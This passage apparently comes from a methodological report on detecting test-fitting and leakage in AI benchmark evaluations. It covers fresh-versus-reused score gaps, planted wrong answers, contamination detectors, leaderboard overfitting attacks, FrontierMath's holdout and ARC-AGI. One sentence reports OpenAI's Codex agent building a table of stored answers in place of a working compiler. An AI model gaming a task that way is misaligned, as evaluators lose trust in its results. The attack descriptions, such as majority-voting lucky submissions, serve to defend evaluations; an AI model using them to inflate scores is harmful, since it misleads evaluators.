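| Improved generally | 80 | 79 | 78 |
| Reallocated | 80 | 79 | 58 |
| Coached on presentation | 80 | 60 | 77 |

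This table would show coaching on a content detail, such as the tourniquet rule, only if some of the old-topic scenarios also avoided that detail.

Whether reallocation counts as test-fitting depends on the task the evaluator announced. If that task was triage in general, the second team's score has risen more than its ability, even though the team has done nothing most engineers would call improper. The fairest response is to report the score for each topic separately, though a coached team's 80 per cent would still be misleading, even for wounds.

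### Other explanations of a gap

Even a gap that chance cannot explain may have nothing to do with leakage. The main alternatives lead to different observations:

| Explanation | What the evaluator would find |
|---|---|
| The fresh set is harder | Unexposed systems of similar ability have the same gap |
| Some fresh scenarios are faulty | Experts reject the credited answer on many that the team failed |
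| Settings affected the sets unequally | Memory or time limits took effect more often on the fresh set |
| The system is brittle | Small edits lower its score as much on fresh scenarios as on reused ones |
| Scorers have become stricter or more lenient | Mixing old and new answers and rescoring them blind changes the gap |
| The underlying model had seen the scenarios | Other systems built on the same model have a similar gap |
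| The team learned real but narrow skills | The gap is confined to topics missing from earlier rounds |

Many teams build their systems on another company's language model. If that company's training data included published scenarios, a team's system may recognise them even though nobody on the team has read them. The evaluator can ask the team to swap in an older model and see whether the gap disappears. The older model may also be weaker, so the evaluator needs to check how the same swap affects a reference system of similar strength.

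*Importance of Data Forensics* points out that an exam form used for years can become easier without anyone stealing questions, because candidates grow familiar with its general content and format. Changes in the curriculum or in who takes the exam can also make a form less useful. Similarly, if the funder of a research programme drops its weakest teams after the dry run, the average score on the reused scenarios will rise even if no system has changed, so the evaluator should follow the same teams from round to round.

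### Tests of cause

Once the evaluator has dealt with these alternatives, it can test whether a particular leak produced the gap. The tests below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest, and most depend on a good exposure record.

A leak cannot explain a gap that existed before it. Suppose the evaluator sent out the dry-run report on 1 March and has copies of the team's system from 20 February and 15 April. If the February version has an adjusted gap of 10 points, the report is not the cause. If the February version has no gap and the April version has one of 10 points, the report may be the cause, but so may anything else the team did between those dates. Timing is more convincing when the evaluator closes a route and the effect stops. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2016) found that a series of reforms to New York's Regents examinations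 eliminated teachers' practice of lifting scores to just above a cutoff.

**Amount of exposure.** If leakage caused the gap, more leakage should usually mean a larger gap. The evaluator can test this with the sample allocation above, because the team received the credited answers to only half of the dry-run scenarios. The evaluator can also count how often a team has seen the same scenarios. HumRRO, a research organisation that reviewed exam security for the US Air Force, noted that some candidates for promotion could take the same specialist test four to seven times, so they were likely to see some questions again. Comparing scenarios within one team is more reliable than comparing teams by how much they know, because the team that asks the evaluator the most questions may also be the most diligent.

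An evaluator can compare the exposed team's gap with that of a team that joined after the dry run, but the two teams may differ in other ways. The evaluator can strengthen the comparison by later giving the new team the report the exposed team received and measuring the new team's gap again. If that gap rises from 2 points to about 12, the same as the exposed team's, the report probably affects the gap.

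**A gap confined to what leaked.** In an earlier example, the evaluator told a developer that every casualty's chance of survival would be between 20 and 90 per cent. Suppose the developer's system scores 78 per cent on fresh scenarios within that range but 52 per cent when some casualties have a chance of 5 or 95 per cent, a drop of 26 points. A system from a team that was never told the range drops only 4 points, from 74 to 70 per cent. A general difference in difficulty would not explain why the first system's weakness begins exactly where the disclosed range ends. The scenarios outside the range must not count towards the official score, since the evaluator promised not to use them.

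The evidence is stronger still if two teams received different information and each does poorly on scenarios that its own information doesn't cover. For example, a team that knew the survival range might fail outside it, while a team that had seen only the two-casualty template might fail with three casualties.

**Exposing a copy.** The evaluator can also test whether the leak could have caused the gap by exposing a copy of the system to the leaked material. It tunes a copy from before the dry run on that material and measures the gap. It tunes a second copy on the same amount of ordinary practice material, because any extra training may change the scores. In the experiments that Xiao and Cheng reanalysed, models trained on leaked questions had a large adjusted gap, and the two models trained on legitimate practice questions had almost none. If the exposed copy of a triage system gains 10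 points on the leaked scenarios and the other copy gains nothing, the leak could have produced the team's gap. This result would not establish that the team used the material, and the method works only if the evaluator can tune the system roughly as the team would have.

**Planted markers.** Exam security has a way to test whether candidates used leaked material. Minks, who helped write technical certification exams, describes how a colleague, Gene Radwin, caught candidates who had bought the answers online. Radwin added easy questions and deliberately marked a wrong answer as correct in the key. Candidates who have memorised the stolen key give the wrong answer to one "Trojan horse" question after another, while competent candidates answer correctly and lose the marks.

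An AI evaluator could put five such questions in its confidential answer file. Suppose unexposed systems pick the planted wrong answer 5 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that an unexposed system gives at least three of the five planted answers is about 0.1 per cent. The evaluator can also find out which copy of the file leaked by planting different wrong answers in different copies.

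The evaluator should put markers only in material that no team is supposed to have. If an official dry-run report contained a wrong answer as a marker, an honest team might train on it, and its system would make worse decisions and appear to have been trained on leaked material. For the same reason, the evaluator should leave the markers out of the score. Markers detect only copied answers, so they won't reveal a team that has learned the template or the range of a parameter and can answer the planted questions correctly.

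### The New York pilots

*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) reports a large field trial of audit questions in New York State's mathematics tests for grades 4, 7 and 8. The state was a good place to test whether audit questions could detect inflation because its scores were almost certainly inflated. Over three years, the average on its eighth-grade test had risen nearly seven times as much as the state's results on the national comparison test rose over a similar period.

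They ran three studies. In one, they placed six audit items in each form of a separate trial test. In another, they placed up to four in each form of the real test. In the third, they used questions the state itself had added on parts of the curriculum it had never tested before. For each pupil, they subtracted the share of audit items answered correctly from the share of ordinary items answered correctly.

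No one had tried the audit items before teachers began preparing pupils for the test, so the researchers could not tell how much of the difference in scores came from inflation and how much from difficulty. They instead checked whether the difference was larger where teachers had the most reason to prepare pupils. American schools gained most from lifting pupils over the "proficient" mark, so the researchers looked at "bubble" pupils, who had scored up to three points below it the year before.

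In grade 4, the difference was larger for bubble pupils in all seven of the trials precise enough to interpret, and every result was statistically significant, six at p < 0.001. Poverty, which earlier research had linked to test preparation, had a weaker and less consistent relationship with the difference. In the study with the most statistical power, its effect was about a third as large as the effect for bubble pupils.

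Other trials found no inflation, for reasons that matter when designing fresh scenarios. Most of the grade 7 audit items were barely harder than the ordinary items, so they probably did not work as audits. The researchers had kept the two kinds of item very similar to avoid unequal difficulty, and recognised that this might leave too little novelty to detect inflation. In one grade, the state seems to have made the whole test less predictable, so the ordinary items were no longer much easier to prepare for than the audit items. The differences were also very noisy because each pupil had only a few audit items.

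The grade 4 results show that a gap can vary with incentives even when its absolute size can't be interpreted. If an AI evaluation programme has a pass mark, the evaluator could check whether teams that scored just below it in the dry run later have the largest gaps, though this pattern would be weak evidence with only two or three teams.

### Phelps's objection

In the 1980s, the physician John Jacob Cannell discovered that every American state was reporting elementary-school scores above the national average. Some researchers attributed such results to high stakes and teaching to the test. Richard Phelps, a critic of this line of research, blames lax security instead. In *The Source of Lake Wobegon* (2010), he argues that nearly all the tests in question had no formal consequences for pupils or teachers. School districts bought the tests, ran them internally and could reuse the same form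 for years, and staff could look at the questions beforehand.

Phelps estimates each state's score inflation by taking how far it scored above the national midpoint and subtracting an allowance for its real standing on the national comparison test. Inflation averaged 10.6 percentage points in 12 states with lax security, 9.7 in five with moderate security and 8.9 in six with tight security, a difference of only 1.7 points between lax and tight. States with high-stakes tests had 3.2 points more inflation than states without them, which Phelps reports as not statistically significant. He acknowledges that the measure is rough, and his classification of security relies on what the states said about their own practices, so the data are too limited to support either side.

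He also cites research on coaching for the SAT, the American college entrance test. A review of 21 published comparisons found that coaching raised scores by only 9 points on the verbal section and 16 on the mathematics section, on scales that each span several hundred points. Koretz and colleagues reply that commercial SAT courses differ from months of preparation in school. They also consider the SAT studies weaker because they have to adjust statistically for differences between coached and uncoached pupils, whereas most studies of school tests compare the same or randomly equivalent groups.

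The New York pilots bear on the dispute but do not settle it. A teacher who corrects pupils' answer sheets can raise scores on ordinary and audit items alike, which would leave no gap. The larger gap for bubble pupils therefore suggests preparation for predictable questions, or advance knowledge of some of them. But the Regents study shows that educators sometimes manipulate scores directly and that better procedures can stop them.

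The two possible causes need different remedies. If someone has copied the scenario file, the AI evaluator must secure its computers. If teams have worked out the template from legitimate dry runs, better security will not help and the evaluator needs new scenario families. Comparing scores on exact repeats with scores on new parameters can help tell the causes apart.

### FrontierMath's holdout

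Leakage is harder to judge when a developer owns the test, as with FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems built by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 questions, and has the problems and solutions except for a holdout of 50. In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. It described the holdout as unseen by OpenAI and as a way to verify results independently.

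The economist Paul Romer disputes that description in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. He says Epoch AI would withhold only the solutions to the 50 problems, and OpenAI would still receive the problem statements. If so, the holdout protects against copied answers but not against a developer that solves the problems itself or practises on similar ones. An exposure record would then need a separate category for these 50 problems, between fully disclosed and fresh.

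Epoch AI does not appear to have published a comparison of OpenAI's scores on the holdout and on the rest. It would be informative only if the gap were large. For a model that solves half of each set, with 50 problems in the holdout and 250 outside it, the margin of error on the gap is about 15 percentage points. Models from other companies could serve as reference systems, since OpenAI has exclusive access to its part of the benchmark. If they also did worse on the holdout, the holdout problems would probably just be harder.

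Old errors in the benchmark may also help detect leakage. Epoch AI released a major update in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Where the stored answer was wrong, a model that had learned the old solutions might still return it. An evaluator could check whether OpenAI's models do this more often than models of similar strength from companies without access. Some matches would occur without leakage, because a model can make the same mistake as the person who wrote the problem.

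### Direct contamination detectors

Several methods try to detect leakage without comparing scores. They look for signs that a language model has trained on particular texts, usually in the probabilities it assigns to words. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three of these methods on 25 models. Only 201 of the 335 results (60 per cent) were correct.

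The first method, LLM Dataset Inference, combines many weak signs of familiarity and compares the suspect texts with similar texts that the model has definitely not seen. Under favourable conditions, with models trained on a large public collection of text called the Pile, it gave the right answer in 28 of 32 cases. It did worse on OLMo 2, a model whose developers disclose its training data. It wrongly flagged the training portions of two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, for all three sizes of the model, although OLMo 2 had not trained on them. This is probably because the training and test portions of these benchmarks differ in style or difficulty, and the method counted that difference as familiarity. An evaluator can make a similar mistake by attributing a gap to test-fitting when the fresh set is simply harder.

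Post-Hoc Dataset Inference replaces unseen texts with artificial ones written by a language model. With 2,000 documents per dataset, it was right in 12 of 32 cases, fewer than the 16 expected by chance. The artificial texts were too easy to tell from real ones. When the researchers used texts from a generator trained on far more data, the method was right in 23 of 32 cases.

CoDeC, the remaining method, shows a model one example from a dataset and checks whether this makes it more or less confident about another. An example usually helps with unfamiliar material, so a loss of confidence suggests that the model already knows the dataset. In tests on the Pile, CoDeC flagged every portion, whether or not the models had trained on it. It can roughly indicate which collections a model knows, but it cannot show which half of a collection leaked.

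An evaluator who assigns scenarios to sets at random can use the undisclosed half as the matched unseen texts that LLM Dataset Inference needs. But Zarzecki and colleagues used 250 texts on each side to train the method's classifier and at least 1,000 for the final test, far more than most blind programmes have. The evaluator also needs the model's word probabilities, which many commercial providers do not share.

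Examining models' internal activations has not solved the problem either. *Excess Separability* trained a simple classifier on these activations, but it detected no contamination in models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated, at either of the two levels of repetition tested. The p-value of the paper's one significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 once the calculation included the uncertainty in the correction for differences between the texts.

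The same paper describes an older test that could suit a small programme. If the order of the scenarios in a file is arbitrary, a model that was not trained on the file should give that order no higher probability than shuffled ones. A model that does give it a higher probability was probably trained on the file. The test needs no assumptions about how the probabilities are distributed, but it misses scenarios that leaked one at a time or in different words.

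A detector can establish that a model has seen the scenarios, but the evaluator still needs to compare scores to learn whether this raised them. *Excess Separability* cites research by Magar and Schwartz, who found that a model can memorise test items without using them to answer. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that openness about training data remains the most reliable basis for claims about a benchmark's integrity. In a blind programme, the exposure record and the teams' own training logs provide that basis.

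### Verdicts and what they justify

The evaluator's response should depend on the strength of the evidence, and a single statistically significant gap is weaker evidence than it looks, especially when few teams have fitted the test. Suppose the comparison flags 80 per cent of teams that have fitted the test and 5 per cent of those that haven't. If one team in five has fitted the test, 80 per cent of the flagged teams will have done so. If only one in twenty has, the figure falls to about 46 per cent.

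A graded scale lets an evaluator act on moderate evidence without accusing anyone:

| Verdict | Typical evidence | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained gap | The adjusted gap is larger than chance allows, but other explanations remain | Lead with the fresh score and check the fresh scenarios |
| Probable test-fitting | The gap recurs on a second fresh set and the main alternatives have failed | Retire the reused scenarios and base decisions on fresh scores |
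| Probable leakage | The gap also follows the exposure record in timing, amount or the property that leaked | Close the route, retire the affected families and rerun the round |
| Confirmed use of leaked material | Several planted answers appear, or an experiment confirms stored answers | Set aside the affected results and open an inquiry |

In the 60-scenario example, the interval for the team's adjusted gap includes zero, so the evaluator cannot reach even the first verdict. It can still lead with the team's fresh score of 65 per cent (interval about 53 to 77). This does an honest team little harm, provided that the evaluator does the same for every team and allows for difficulty when comparing rounds.

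A rerun is expensive and takes time. The plan for DARPA's In the Moment program left about two months between the final evaluation and the agency's decision on whether to continue each team's work. An evaluator on that schedule would need spare scenarios ready before the round began. A rerun should normally include every team, because retesting only one would give that team an extra chance or an extra burden.

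The evaluator should set the scale before the round, when it does not know which team the results will embarrass, because organisations are often reluctant to suspect people they know. Watkins Schoenig (2016), writing about the American bar exam, reports that testing staff often assure security professionals that their own examinees do not cheat, even though others do.

Before the evaluator publishes a verdict, the team should see the evidence and have time to answer. The team may know something the evaluator has missed, such as a software fault that cut off long scenarios, and it should be able to propose a check for the evaluator to run. Showing the team the fresh scenarios would spoil them for later rounds, so the evaluator can release a few that it was going to retire anyway, or let an independent expert examine the rest on the team's behalf. If the suspected leak came from the evaluator's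 own staff, as in the survival range example, someone other than the evaluator should make the final decision.

The verdicts explain what happened to the scores but rarely reveal anyone's intentions. A team that trained on a stolen file, a team that innocently reused its own dry-run logs, and a team that tried 50 sets of instructions and kept the best can all have the same gap. Planted answers prove that leaked material reached the system, but a contractor may have added it to a large body of training data without telling anyone. Even a table of stored answers may not have been written by a person, as when OpenAI's Codex agent built one instead of a working compiler. To establish intent, investigators need other evidence, such as messages, file-access logs and interviews, and they need to know what the rules allowed. A developer who used everything in an official dry-run report may have fitted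 its system to the test without breaking any rules.

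## What it means when no gap appears

Suppose another team's system passes 45 of 60 reused scenarios (75 per cent) and 44 of 60 fresh ones (73 per cent), and a reference system scores the same on both sets. A gap this small (1.7 points) is not enough to rule out test-fitting. The 95 per cent interval for the gap runs from about −14 to 17 points, and some kinds of fitting would leave no gap even in a much larger test.

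### Four explanations and how to tell them apart

The simplest explanation is that the team has not fitted its system to the test. The evaluator can't prove this, but it can check whether its comparison would have detected such fitting. It can run both sets of scenarios on a copy of the system that it has deliberately exposed to the dry-run material, as in the earlier tests of cause. If the copy shows a clear gap and the team's system shows none, the team's result is reassuring. If the copy shows no gap either, the comparison could not have detected that kind of fitting.

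A real gap may also go undetected because there are too few scenarios. To rule out a gap of more than 5 points, the confidence interval for the gap must lie entirely within 5 points of zero. With scores of around 75 per cent, this takes about 580 scenarios per set, even if the observed gap is exactly zero. An evaluator with only 60 should report that the gap could be as large as 17 points, and add fresh scenarios in later rounds. Small sets can also make a system look test-fitted when it isn't. *MS MARCO* (2021) compares search systems on 5,793 public queries and 45 private ones. The system that led on the public queries ranked about third or fourth on the private ones, depending on the measure. Its private rank was much less certain, so the drop could be due to chance.

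The gap may also be missing because the fresh scenarios share whatever property leaked, such as a template, a parameter's range or the scoring rule. The evaluator then needs a new scenario family, scenarios outside the leaked range or a second way of scoring the answers.

Finally, the leak may have helped the team on both the reused and the fresh scenarios, for example because someone sent them the whole scenario file. The evaluator should then write replacement scenarios after every team has frozen its system, and store them separately. Wrong answers planted in the original file would also help reveal such a leak.

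The invented scores below, in per cent, show what these follow-ups might find if all the sets are equally hard:

| What happened | Reused | Supposedly fresh | Replacements from the same templates | New families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fitting | 78 | 77 | 78 | 77 |
| Fitting to exact scenarios, hidden by chance | 78 | 77 | 68 | 68 |
| Fitting to the templates | 78 | 77 | 78 | 61 |
| Both sets leaked | 78 | 77 | 67 | 66 |

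The second and fourth rows look almost the same. To tell them apart, the evaluator compares scores on the supposedly fresh scenarios with scores on the replacements. If the difference is larger than chance is likely to produce, the supposedly fresh set probably leaked. Otherwise, the evaluator can combine the two sets into one larger fresh set and calculate the gap again. With 60 scenarios in each set, a 10-point difference could come from either chance or a leak, so the evaluator has to rely on the exposure record.

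### How repeated scoring reveals a test

A team can fit its system to a test even if the evaluator reports nothing but total scores. The theory starts with a system that its developers finished before anyone scored it on *n* questions. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its score differs from its long-run score by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2ε²n). If a team submits *k* systems, all fixed in advance, the chance that at least one score is that far off is at most *k* times as large:

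2k exp(−2ε²n).

Holding this chance fixed and solving for ε gives a possible error that grows roughly as √(log k / n). Because of the logarithm, the possible error rises slowly with the number of submissions, k. Going from 20 submissions to 400 raises it by only about 41 per cent.

The calculation fails when a team uses earlier scores to choose its next system, because the new system then depends on the test questions. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) began the general study of this problem in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. They showed that if an analyst asks for many averages from the same data, the data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of requests when the requests are fixed in advance. When each request can depend on earlier answers, and the answers are exact averages, the data needed grows in proportion to the number of requests. A single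 change of plan can cause this problem, because an analyst can use one batch of requests to reconstruct most of the data and then ask for a badly misleading average.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe a simple attack on a competition's ranking. Suppose a team knows nothing about triage and faces 60 questions with two options each. It submits 20 sets of answers chosen by tossing a coin, and the evaluator returns a total score for each. By luck, about nine sets score above 50 per cent, and these average about 56 per cent. The team keeps only these sets and makes a final one by choosing, for each question, the answer that most of them give.

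On average, the final set will get about 63 per cent of the 60 questions right, but only 50 per cent of any other questions. Each kept set matches the credited answers slightly more often than chance, and a majority vote increases that advantage. With n questions and k sets, each set's advantage is proportional to 1/√n, and combining the sets multiplies it by an amount proportional to √k. The inflation in the score therefore grows roughly as √(k/n) while it remains small.

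For 20 submissions, the two formulas and the attack give these results:

| Questions | Fixed in advance, √(ln k / n) | Responding to scores, √(k / n) | Average inflation from the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 13 points |
| 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1 point |

The formulas omit constants, so their values show how the rows compare but not how large the error is in percentage points. By either formula, the possible error is about 13 times as large with 60 questions as with 10,000.

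Rounding the scores gives little protection. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack works even if each reported score is wrong by up to 1/√n, which is 13 percentage points for 60 questions. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) argue in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that more answer options help, but many triage questions have only two.

No serious team would submit coin tosses, but a team might well try 20 sets of instructions, keep the ones that score best and combine their answers by vote. If all 20 sets are in fact equally good, the combined score will benefit from luck in much the same way.

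Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so the team can't tell which of its other submissions were slightly lucky. This may also explain why honest teams often do little harm by reusing a test, since a team that only checks whether its latest version is clearly better than its previous best is in effect following the Ladder's rule.

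### Why large test sets have held up

Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, provides the largest body of evidence on repeated scoring. Organisers usually split the test data into a public part, on which competitors see their scores throughout the competition, and a private part, which decides the winner. In 2014 Dwork and colleagues wrote that comparing the two scores frequently revealed significant overfitting, citing examples and discussions on Kaggle's site.

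*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) later found much less overfitting across 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Most of the competitions split their data at random, so a difference between the two scores was unlikely to come from unequal difficulty. This makes them cleaner evidence than the rebuilt image tests described earlier.

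The researchers looked most closely at 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In all but five, the average difference between public and private scores was within about 2 points, and it favoured the private set about as often as the public one. The scores matched closely even in a competition with 35,247 submissions. The best submissions had more time to adapt to the public set and showed signs of fitting in some competitions, but the effect was typically less than 1 point. These small differences were often larger than chance would produce, so the study does not rule out fitting, but it shows that any fitting was too small to change which submissions were best.

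Individual competitors can still be misled. *Towards impactful challenges* (2023) describes one whose program submitted slightly altered versions of a system five times a day, the maximum allowed. One lucky version took first place in the public ranking, but the competitor came seventh in the private one. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) presents several competitions with large differences between public and private scores, and calls the forecasting competition M5 a classic case. These examples are weaker evidence of fitting, because the paper selected competitions for their large differences. In forecasting, the public and private parts of the test also usually cover different periods, one of which may be harder to predict.

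The effects are small partly because competing systems resemble each other. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that a typical pair was either both right or both wrong on 85 per cent of images, compared with the 62 per cent expected if their mistakes were independent. When two systems give nearly the same answers, chance affects their scores in nearly the same way, so scoring the second adds little risk of a misleading result. They calculated that this similarity lets a test-maker safely score about four times as many models.

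Similarity between wordings also reduces the effect of luck in small programmes. In the earlier example of a developer who keeps the best of three wordings on 12 questions, luck added 12 points because the wordings' errors were independent. If any two wordings were both right or both wrong on 88 per cent of questions, luck would add only about 6 points.

*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) bounds the possible fitting by the length of a system's description. At most 2ᵇ systems can be described in *b* bits, so replacing *k* with 2ᵇ in the formula for fixed submissions gives a possible error of roughly √(b/n). This works even if the developers looked at test scores, provided that the description includes everything they could have learned from them.

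Arora and Zhang imagine a referee who knows everything that was known when the test was made, and nothing discovered since. A description of a model written for this referee can mention older methods by name but has to spell out newer ones, which may have become popular because they scored well on the test. For example, describing batch normalisation, a technique that makes neural networks easier to train, takes about 100 bits.

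By this method, a full description of the image classifier ResNet-152 takes between 426 and 1,032 bits, depending on how Arora and Zhang count English text and whether the referee already knows AlexNet, an influential earlier model. ResNet-152's five best guesses missed the right label for 4.49 per cent of 50,000 ImageNet pictures. With 95 per cent confidence, its true error rate is at most 7.4 to 9.5 per cent. So fitting to those pictures could have hidden at most 3 to 5 percentage points of error, and perhaps far less.

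### Small pools and detailed debriefs

This evidence is much less reassuring for a programme with 60 scenarios. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 10,000 test examples to protect against fitting, although they say a reliable recommendation would need more research. Of their five competitions with large differences, four had very little data. One had a public set of 90 examples, and two had private sets of 100 and 209. The fourth had about 4,000 brain recordings, but they came from only seven people, much like a large set of triage scenarios generated from seven templates. The researchers did not count these competitions as examples of fitting, because small sets also make scores noisy, but they are the study's closest comparison for a triage evaluator.

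The description-length method gives no useful guarantee at this size either. At one bit per character, one 80-character line of instructions is 80 bits long. With instructions of that length, if a system fails 25 per cent of 60 scenarios, the method could not rule out a true failure rate above 50 per cent.

Small programmes also tend to give more detailed feedback than Kaggle does. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) measure feedback in bits. If a team has received *b* bits about a test, its next system can take at most 2ᵇ different forms, and the upper limit on the chance of a misleading score rises by the same factor. A total score on 60 questions has 61 possible values, or just under 6 bits. A report that marks each two-option question right or wrong can contain 60 bits, which is enough to reveal the whole answer key and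 raises the limit by a factor of about a billion billion.

Once a team has the scenarios and the credited answers, the number of official submissions hardly matters. A team might enter only three rounds but score thousands of versions of its system on its own computers. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues, 2016) shows how far such a search can go. The researchers simulated 120 cases with 1,000 measurements each and shuffled the outcomes so that no measurement could really predict them. They then split the cases into sets of about 40 for training, public scoring and final scoring.

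Their simulated competitor built a prediction from ten measurements, choosing each by trying all the remaining ones and watching the public score. This took almost 10,000 submissions. On the public set, the prediction's error fell to about 0.4, where 1 is the error from always guessing the average. On the final set, the expected error was still about 1. The search succeeded even though the Ladder controlled the public scores, because each real improvement in the score revealed which measurement had caused it. To prevent this, the researchers added randomness to the reported scores.

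Real tests have faced similar numbers of submissions. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the ARC Prize organisers acknowledged that by 2024 they had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. With *k* = 10,000 and *n* = 100, √(k/n) is 10, so the worst-case theory gives no guarantee against test-fitting. Competitors did not necessarily fit their systems to those tasks, since most were not running an attack.

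When the pool is small, the safest approach is to base the final result only on examples that have never contributed to a reported score, as *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends for competitions. A triage evaluator can do this and still debrief teams in detail, as long as the debriefs cover only scenarios it will not use to rank those teams again.

All these limits concern fitting to particular questions, and they assume the test questions are a random sample of the questions that matter. Even 10,000 scenarios from one template give no protection against fitting to the template.

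### ARC-AGI and fitting to a whole family

ARC Prize believes that this has happened to two of its own benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which are older than the puzzle games described above. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The designers gave every task a different rule so that nobody could prepare for it, and they kept the official test tasks unpublished. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 fully private tasks and 120 semi-private ones. The semi-private tasks carry some risk of leakage because commercial models have processed them.

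Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argue in *ARC Prize 2025* that these precautions are no longer enough. Memorising the public tasks does not give a model the answers to the private ones, but if the two groups are very similar, training on enough public material about ARC can make the model good at ARC tasks in general. The researchers say this is now happening with both benchmarks.

Chollet and colleagues draw their evidence from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize's software gives a model each grid as an array of numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours. But in its reasoning, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. The researchers conclude that the model's training data contained so much ARC material that it could recognise the benchmark from the format alone.

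The colour codes are good evidence of exposure but weak evidence of inflated scores. The codes are public, so the model need not have seen any private task, and knowing that 3 means green does not reveal a puzzle's rule. Chollet and colleagues believe this familiarity helps models solve the tasks, but say they cannot measure by how much. They also cannot tell whether the fitting was accidental or intentional. Comparing public and private scores would not answer either question, because a model that has learned the task family will do well on both sets.

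An evaluator could measure part of the effect by recoding the grids, for instance by replacing numbers with letters. If scores fell, familiarity with the usual format probably helped, although the new format might also make the puzzles slightly harder to read. Recoding would not remove a model's knowledge of the kinds of rules ARC's designers like to use.

Another, more favourable interpretation is that learning a family of tasks is a real skill. ARC's public training tasks exist partly so that solvers can learn the format and the basic concepts. The team that won the 2025 competition relied heavily on artificially generated training data and scored 24 per cent on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. A system that practises on some puzzles and then solves unseen ones with different rules has learned more than a list of answers. Chollet and colleagues say that AI reasoning systems reflect genuine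 progress and can adapt to tasks somewhat removed from what they know. Similarly, a medic who works through hundreds of practice cases may get better at real triage as well as at practice cases.

The two interpretations differ on what the score should measure. If it should only measure how well a system solves grid puzzles, learning that family of puzzles does not inflate it. But ARC-AGI is meant to measure how efficiently a system learns to solve problems it was not prepared for, so a model trained on a lot of ARC material may score higher than its ability to handle unfamiliar problems warrants.

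Some systems need no such study. CompressARC, an entry in the 2025 competition, starts each puzzle with an untrained network and learns only from that puzzle's examples. It solved 20 to 34 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 4 per cent of ARC-AGI-2 tasks. It is still an imperfect baseline, because its designers knew the puzzle family when they built it.

A better test would compare two copies of the same model, one of which has practised on ARC puzzles. Suppose the practised copy scores 20 points higher on unseen ARC puzzles. If it also scores 15 points higher on a new kind of reasoning puzzle, most of what it learned is general. If it gains nothing there, the skill is real but confined to ARC. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, which introduces a new family of tasks, cannot replace this experiment because its games also require exploration, planning and memory. A model could do badly on them for reasons unrelated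 to its practice on the older puzzles.
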